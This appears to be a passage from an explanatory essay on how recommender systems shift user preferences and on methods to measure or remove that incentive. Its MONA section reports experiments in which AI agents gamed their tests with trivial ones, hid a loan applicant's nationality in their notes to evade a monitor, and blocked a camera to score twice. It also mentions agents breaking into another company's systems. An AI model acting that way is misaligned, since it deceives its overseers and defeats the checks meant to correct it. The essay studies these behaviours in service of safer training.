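Like shorter A/B tests, a holdout misses changes that affect both groups, such as changes in what creators make. A holdout that begins in a platform's fifth year also can't show what happened in the first four.

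### Estimating what would have happened without a title

Netflix's counterfactual measurements don't require a long wait, because they use records of choices that the recommender made partly at random. The system logs the probability it gave to each title it picked, and Guo and colleagues weight each outcome by the inverse of that probability. If someone played a title that had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing, the play counts ten times, to make up for similar occasions when the system picked something else.

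To estimate what would happen if a title were missing, they use only the logged choices that the system would also have made without it. These are the occasions when the system showed its first choice, or its second choice if the first was the missing title.

For recommenders that filter titles in several stages, they split a title's contribution into two parts:

contribution = irreplaceability × universality

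Irreplaceability is how much engagement a title adds when it is eligible to appear, and universality is how often it is eligible. Suppose a documentary is eligible for 10 per cent of users and adds 5 minutes of viewing for each of them, while a sitcom is eligible for 80 per cent and adds 1 minute. Averaged over all users, the documentary adds 0.5 minutes and the sitcom 0.8. A producer who saw only these averages might not realise that the documentary was much harder to replace.

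The method has caught at least one fault in a live system. One title's estimated contribution fell suddenly while those of similar titles held steady, and engineers found that the model had been learning from wrongly attributed labels. The main drawback is that the recommender must sometimes show titles it doesn't rank highest. Estimates for rarely shown titles are also noisy, so Guo and colleagues require at least 100 observations for rows of titles on the home page.

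Changes in taste are harder to detect this way. If years of recommendations have led viewers to love reality shows, removing one today will reduce engagement a lot, and the method will count that drop as the show's own contribution. Measuring a longer-term outcome, such as whether people stay subscribed, still wouldn't reveal where their tastes came from.

### Auditing from outside

Researchers without access to a company's logs can create test accounts, give each a different history and compare what each is shown. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) describes a test with ten such accounts on Google and ten on Bing. Each account clicked on results from one assigned news site, and a control account on each search engine searched but clicked on nothing. After 30 days, neither search engine had moved the assigned sites up the rankings. This surprised the researchers, who had expected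 any personalisation to grow as the accounts built up history.

That result is old and concerns search, so it is weak evidence about today's video feeds. Test accounts are still an easy way to learn how a ranking responds to a known history, and they can reveal differences that a company hasn't disclosed. But they have no tastes, so they can't show whether recommendations change people.

A browser extension can run the same kind of test on people. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes one for X. The extension intercepted new posts before they appeared, sent them to the researchers' server for scoring, and displayed them in a different order. It also inserted survey questions into the feed as if they were posts. Such an extension lets researchers run experiments without the platform's help, but they have to recruit volunteers,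 and a desktop extension doesn't reach people who use the phone app.

### How far could a platform move people?

An incentive to steer people matters little if the platform can't do it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering with performative power, which measures how much a platform could change some outcome by changing its algorithm:

PP = sup over a in A of (1/|Q|) · Σ_q E‖z_{a₀}(q) − z_a(q)‖

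In this formula, a₀ is what the platform does now, A is a set of alternatives it could adopt, Q is the population, and z is the outcome of interest. For each alternative, we work out how much the outcome would change on average across the population. Performative power is the largest of these averages.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) estimated this for search engines. Over five months, their browser extension randomly rearranged the results of 85 volunteers' everyday searches, which gave about 45,600 usable clicks. The population was the set of searches, and the outcome was whether the user clicked the result the search engine had ranked first.

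Swapping Google's first two results cut clicks on the original first result from 43 to 24 per cent. Swapping the first and third cut them by 27 percentage points. Google's performative power over these clicks is therefore at least 0.27, and could be higher because the researchers tried only a few small changes. Adverts and shopping boxes reduced clicks further. On searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, moving the first result down and placing these elements above it cut its clicks by 66 per cent.

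Whichever order the extension used, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all of these rankings are close to performatively stable, so click data would appear to support almost any of them. Google's own first choice still got more clicks in the top position than other results did there, so its order wasn't arbitrary.

The researchers designed the experiment with competition law in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. To show how a regulator might use their figures, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a rival that gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, 70 per cent of them while it ranks in the top two results. If the rival would lose about 53 per cent of those clicks when Google demoted it and added boxes, then Google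 could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 per cent, of the rival's traffic.

Sometimes existing research is enough for an estimate. *Performative Power* (2022) used earlier data on search adverts, in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first brought 0.0048 more clicks per view, a 21 per cent increase.

The search experiment's obvious weaknesses are that the researchers had contacted the volunteers personally and that only about 600 searches were on Bing. A more basic limit is the researchers' assumption that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect what the user does in later ones. They kept their changes small partly to make this reasonable. In the Commission's own investigation, an experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because users reacted to the poorer results. The assumption makes it possible to measure position effects cleanly, but it also excludes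 lasting changes in people. An experiment to measure power over tastes would have to run long enough to record something like what viewers choose six months later. Even then, it would measure only the platform's ability to change tastes, and researchers would still need other evidence to tell whether the platform was doing so.

### Predicting the shift before launch

Field experiments and holdouts reveal harm only after people have experienced it. In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues proposed predicting how a new recommender would change people's preferences before deploying it.

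They start with records of the items each user saw and chose. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates the user's current preferences u. It never observes preferences directly, so the researchers have to assume how preferences lead to choices. In their model, the chance of choosing item x from the list on offer is proportional to

(share of x in the list) × exp(β·⟨u, x⟩)

where ⟨u, x⟩ is how well the item matches the preferences, and β is how consistently people choose the best match. Training adjusts the network until its estimated preferences predict the choices that people actually made.

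The network can then simulate how users would respond to a recommender that nobody has used yet. The new recommender offers a list, the network predicts the user's choice, and the researchers add this predicted choice to the user's history. They repeat this many times for many users to see how tastes would change.

The next step is to decide which changes to worry about. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good or bad changes. Instead, they choose some "safe shifts" that they consider unlikely to be very harmful and flag anything far from them. One safe option is for preferences to stay as they were at the start. Another is for them to develop as they would if the recommender chose items at random, which the researchers call natural preference shifts. They measure the distance from a safe shift as

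D = Σ_t E[r(u_t) − r(u_t^safe)]

where r(u) is how engaging the chosen items would be to someone with preferences u. Suppose a viewer's chosen videos score 8 by the tastes she has developed, but would score only 3 by the tastes she started with. The distance is 5, which suggests that the recommender is serving tastes she didn't have before.

Engineers can also train a recommender to avoid such shifts. The new objective scores the chosen items against the user's current preferences, her initial preferences and those she would have had with random recommendations, then adds the three scores, which had equal weight in the experiments. A recommender that wins someone over to videos she used to dislike gains on the first score but loses on the second.

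### What the simulations found

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check the predictions. They represented preferences as directions on a circle. All the users started near the same point. Users with preferences in some parts of the circle chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences there.

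The table gives the scores for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The far-sighted ones used reinforcement learning to maximise the objective over the whole series of recommendations.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, ordinary | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, ordinary | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
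| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but users would have disliked its choices if their tastes had stayed as they were. The short-sighted one moved tastes in the same direction but less strongly, so shortening the horizon only reduced the problem. With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender kept tastes much closer to both safe options.

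Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily. The large improvements in the other two columns are less surprising than they look, because the penalised recommender was trained to raise exactly those scores.

A real company would have to train and test on predicted users, so the researchers also tried this. The penalty still worked, and engagement fell by only about 14 per cent, from 6.40 to 5.48. But the network overestimated the ordinary recommender's combined score on the three measures, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The penalised recommender's estimated and true scores were much closer, at 15.15 and 15.52. The network therefore ranked the two correctly, but a company that approved any recommender with an estimated score above 5 would have approved both.

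### Learning from people the system has already changed

The method is circular in a way that is hard to avoid. To predict how people would respond to a new recommender, the network has to learn from people who have been using earlier ones. The preferences recorded as someone's initial ones may already be the result of years of recommendations. If a platform has always promoted dramatic videos, its records may also include nobody who spent six months with a calm feed, so the network has to predict the effects of such a feed without any direct examples.

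Carroll and colleagues hope that real records will come from many different recommenders, which would give the network more variety to learn from. Holdouts, random recommendations and records from new users would also help, although new users may have used a rival platform. Even the random baseline may partly reflect the old ranking, because creators may have adapted the catalogue to it.

The assumed link between preferences and choices is another weak point. In the simulations, a wrong assumption made the network worse at predicting choices, and a company could detect this in its own data. But if two accounts of people's tastes predict the same choices, the company can't tell from the data which is right.

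The penalty also applies to good changes that neither baseline includes, such as a new love of opera, so the engineers' choice of baseline would largely determine which changes the system avoids.

### Removing the credit for changing people

Designers can stop rewarding the system for what it gains by changing people's tastes, rather than penalising the change itself. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are one example.

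Their method gives an action credit only for the reward it would bring if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action. Let Z be the delicate part, a the action and ā the default action. The system then maximises

U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is what Z would have been under ā. On a video platform, a recommendation would get credit for clicks from people with the tastes they would have had anyway. The click model that Everitt and colleagues proposed is a special case of this.

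Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Even after a push, the new objective scores the short path as though the person were still there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person has already fallen in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because the objective lets it respond to changes in the world while giving it no reason to cause them.

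They then tried the method on the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate but leaving the recommender free to win users' loyalty. The outer loop scored each recommender by how well it would have done if users' interests had not responded to its recommendations. Over 100 runs, this slowed the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Context swapping also reduced the drift at first, but eventually increased it.

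The interests still drifted, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it repeatedly showed each user the same topics. Removing the incentive doesn't remove these side effects, so the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning unlikely to come to harm when nobody is trying to influence it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be stable, since these already withstand pressure from many sides, but acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

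The method also needs an estimate of how people would have developed under the default action. Experiments alone can't provide this estimate over more than one step, so a company would need further assumptions or a simulation. A platform would probably have to use a model of changing tastes like the one Carroll and colleagues trained, which would have the same circularity.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

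Short-sighted training also removes credit for later gains, but the resulting system may be useless for tasks that require planning. *MONA*, from researchers at Google DeepMind, tries to keep some of the planning by adding a judge. At each step, the agent maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

where r^I is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and r^A is the judge's approval. The judge estimates how useful the action will be later, but must do so without seeing what actually happens.

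One experiment asked a language model to write tests for a program and then write the program. The model earned one reward if the tests were correct, even if they were too easy, and another if the program passed them. Suppose, as an invented example, that easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point, and that the program then earns 1 point with easy tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with both rewards, so it favours easy tests by 2 points to 1.6. *MONA* credits the first step with a judge's rating of the tests instead of the program's later score. If the judge gives easy tests 0.2 and thorough tests 0.8, *MONA* favours thorough tests by 1.8 points to 1.2.

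The experiment turned out much like this. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. It scored high in training but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The *MONA* agent scored lower in training but much better on the separate tests. In another experiment, an ordinary agent learned to hide an applicant's nationality in its notes on a loan application so it could use it later without alerting a monitor. In a third, set in a simple grid world, the ordinary agent blocked a camera so it could score twice. The *MONA* agents learned neither trick.

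In the coding experiment, then, the performance given up was mostly illusory. The method's real drawback is that an agent can't learn a strategy whose value the judge fails to see. The paper gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which beat a leading player in 2016 partly through a move that experts at first thought was a blunder. A judge who shared their view would have taught the program not to play it. For this reason, the 2025 paper recommends against using the method on current systems, whose risks it considered limited. Since then, agents have spent several days breaking into another company's systems, so the risks may now outweigh the drawback. But the experiments with language models had only two steps, so they are weak evidence about tasks that last for days.

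*MONA* doesn't prevent exploits that are rewarded within a single step. A chatbot that flatters a user gets its thumbs-up immediately, so this training would still favour flattery. The judge's approval must also not depend on outcomes, because the experiments showed that multi-step exploits can return when it does. A platform could easily break this rule by accident. If engineers regularly updated the judge to approve whatever had kept viewers subscribed, they would restore the long-term incentive the method was meant to remove.

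### Asking people what they want

Companies can also keep the training method and improve the measure. Meta now asks some Facebook users how they felt about a short video they have just watched, and uses the answers to train its recommendations. It adjusts for some kinds of people being more likely to answer. Social Media Today reports Meta's claim that its recommendations now match people's true interests more than 70 per cent of the time, up from 48.3 per cent.

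The article doesn't explain how Meta calculated either figure or confirm that both measure the same thing, so the improvement may not be as large as it sounds. If Meta judges the match by the same kind of survey it used for training, the higher figure means the model has become better at predicting survey answers. That is probably useful, since a person may watch a video to the end and still regret it.

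Users can also correct the feed themselves, with controls such as "not interested". Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, cite evidence that people rarely use these controls, partly because they can't tell what they do. Even on platforms that let people build their own feeds, only a small fraction ever do.

Their system, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, is meant to make this easier. Users describe what they want more or less of, and the extension occasionally asks whether a video fits the description. It also suggests new preferences when it detects a possible mismatch, for example when someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one. It adds and removes videos directly, and simulates viewing behaviour so that YouTube's own algorithm adjusts.

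In a ten-day study of fifteen people, Barua and colleagues compared this with a version in which users had to take the initiative. People using the full system wanted to see 49.3 per cent of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20.3 per cent in the other group. They changed their stated preferences 11.5 times on average, while the other group hardly changed theirs. Both groups found their version about equally easy to use.

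With so few people, the figures could easily be very different in a larger study. Some of the improvement is also to be expected, because the extension inserted videos that matched what people had asked for. The results suggest that people will express preferences if the system prompts them at the right moment. But the prompts also influence people. If the extension suggests a preference based on what someone has been watching, and the feed chose those videos, the suggestion may reinforce a taste that the feed created.

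### Does a better proxy remove the problem?

YouTube moved from clicks to watch time to valued watchtime, and each change addressed a real fault in the previous measure. But each new measure still depended on viewers' tastes, which recommendations can influence. Under the four premises, a system trained to raise survey scores could still gain by making people easier to satisfy. A better proxy therefore seems likely to postpone the problem in most cases. The delay can still be valuable, particularly if the proxy removes the most harmful way of raising the score and the company keeps looking for other harmful ways.

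A company could make the delay longer by keeping one measure out of training. For example, it might train on surveys about individual videos, and separately ask people every few months whether they are happy with how they spend their time. If the first measure rose while the second fell, the company would have a warning. But if managers began using the second measure to decide what to launch, it too would become a target and a less useful warning, much as OpenAI's user ratings did once they were used as a reward.

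Only a proxy that the system can't affect, such as preferences people stated before they joined, would entirely remove the incentive to change their tastes. But such a measure would become outdated as people changed for their own reasons. To follow people's tastes without giving the system a reason to change them, designers would have to separate the system's influence from everything else. Path-specific objectives attempt this, but they need a good model of how people would have changed without the system.

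### Who can check?

Most of these methods depend on information that only the company has, and the company may have little reason to look for a problem that raises its main measure. The European Union's Digital Services Act partly addresses this by letting approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. Records of what people saw and watched would let them describe how viewing has changed. To find out whether the ranking caused the change, they would also need results from holdouts, the probabilities behind random recommendations, or predictions from earlier models.

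In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem during training, whereas an audit of the finished model might come too late. But the evaluator would need permission to examine the training. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR accepted a restriction that left out training. Under the same restriction, an embedded evaluator could describe what an agent did and still be unable to say whether training on its score had caused the behaviour.

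Access also can't recover evidence that no longer exists. If a platform has deleted its old models and never kept a holdout, an outside researcher with full access would have the same ambiguous records as the company's own engineers.
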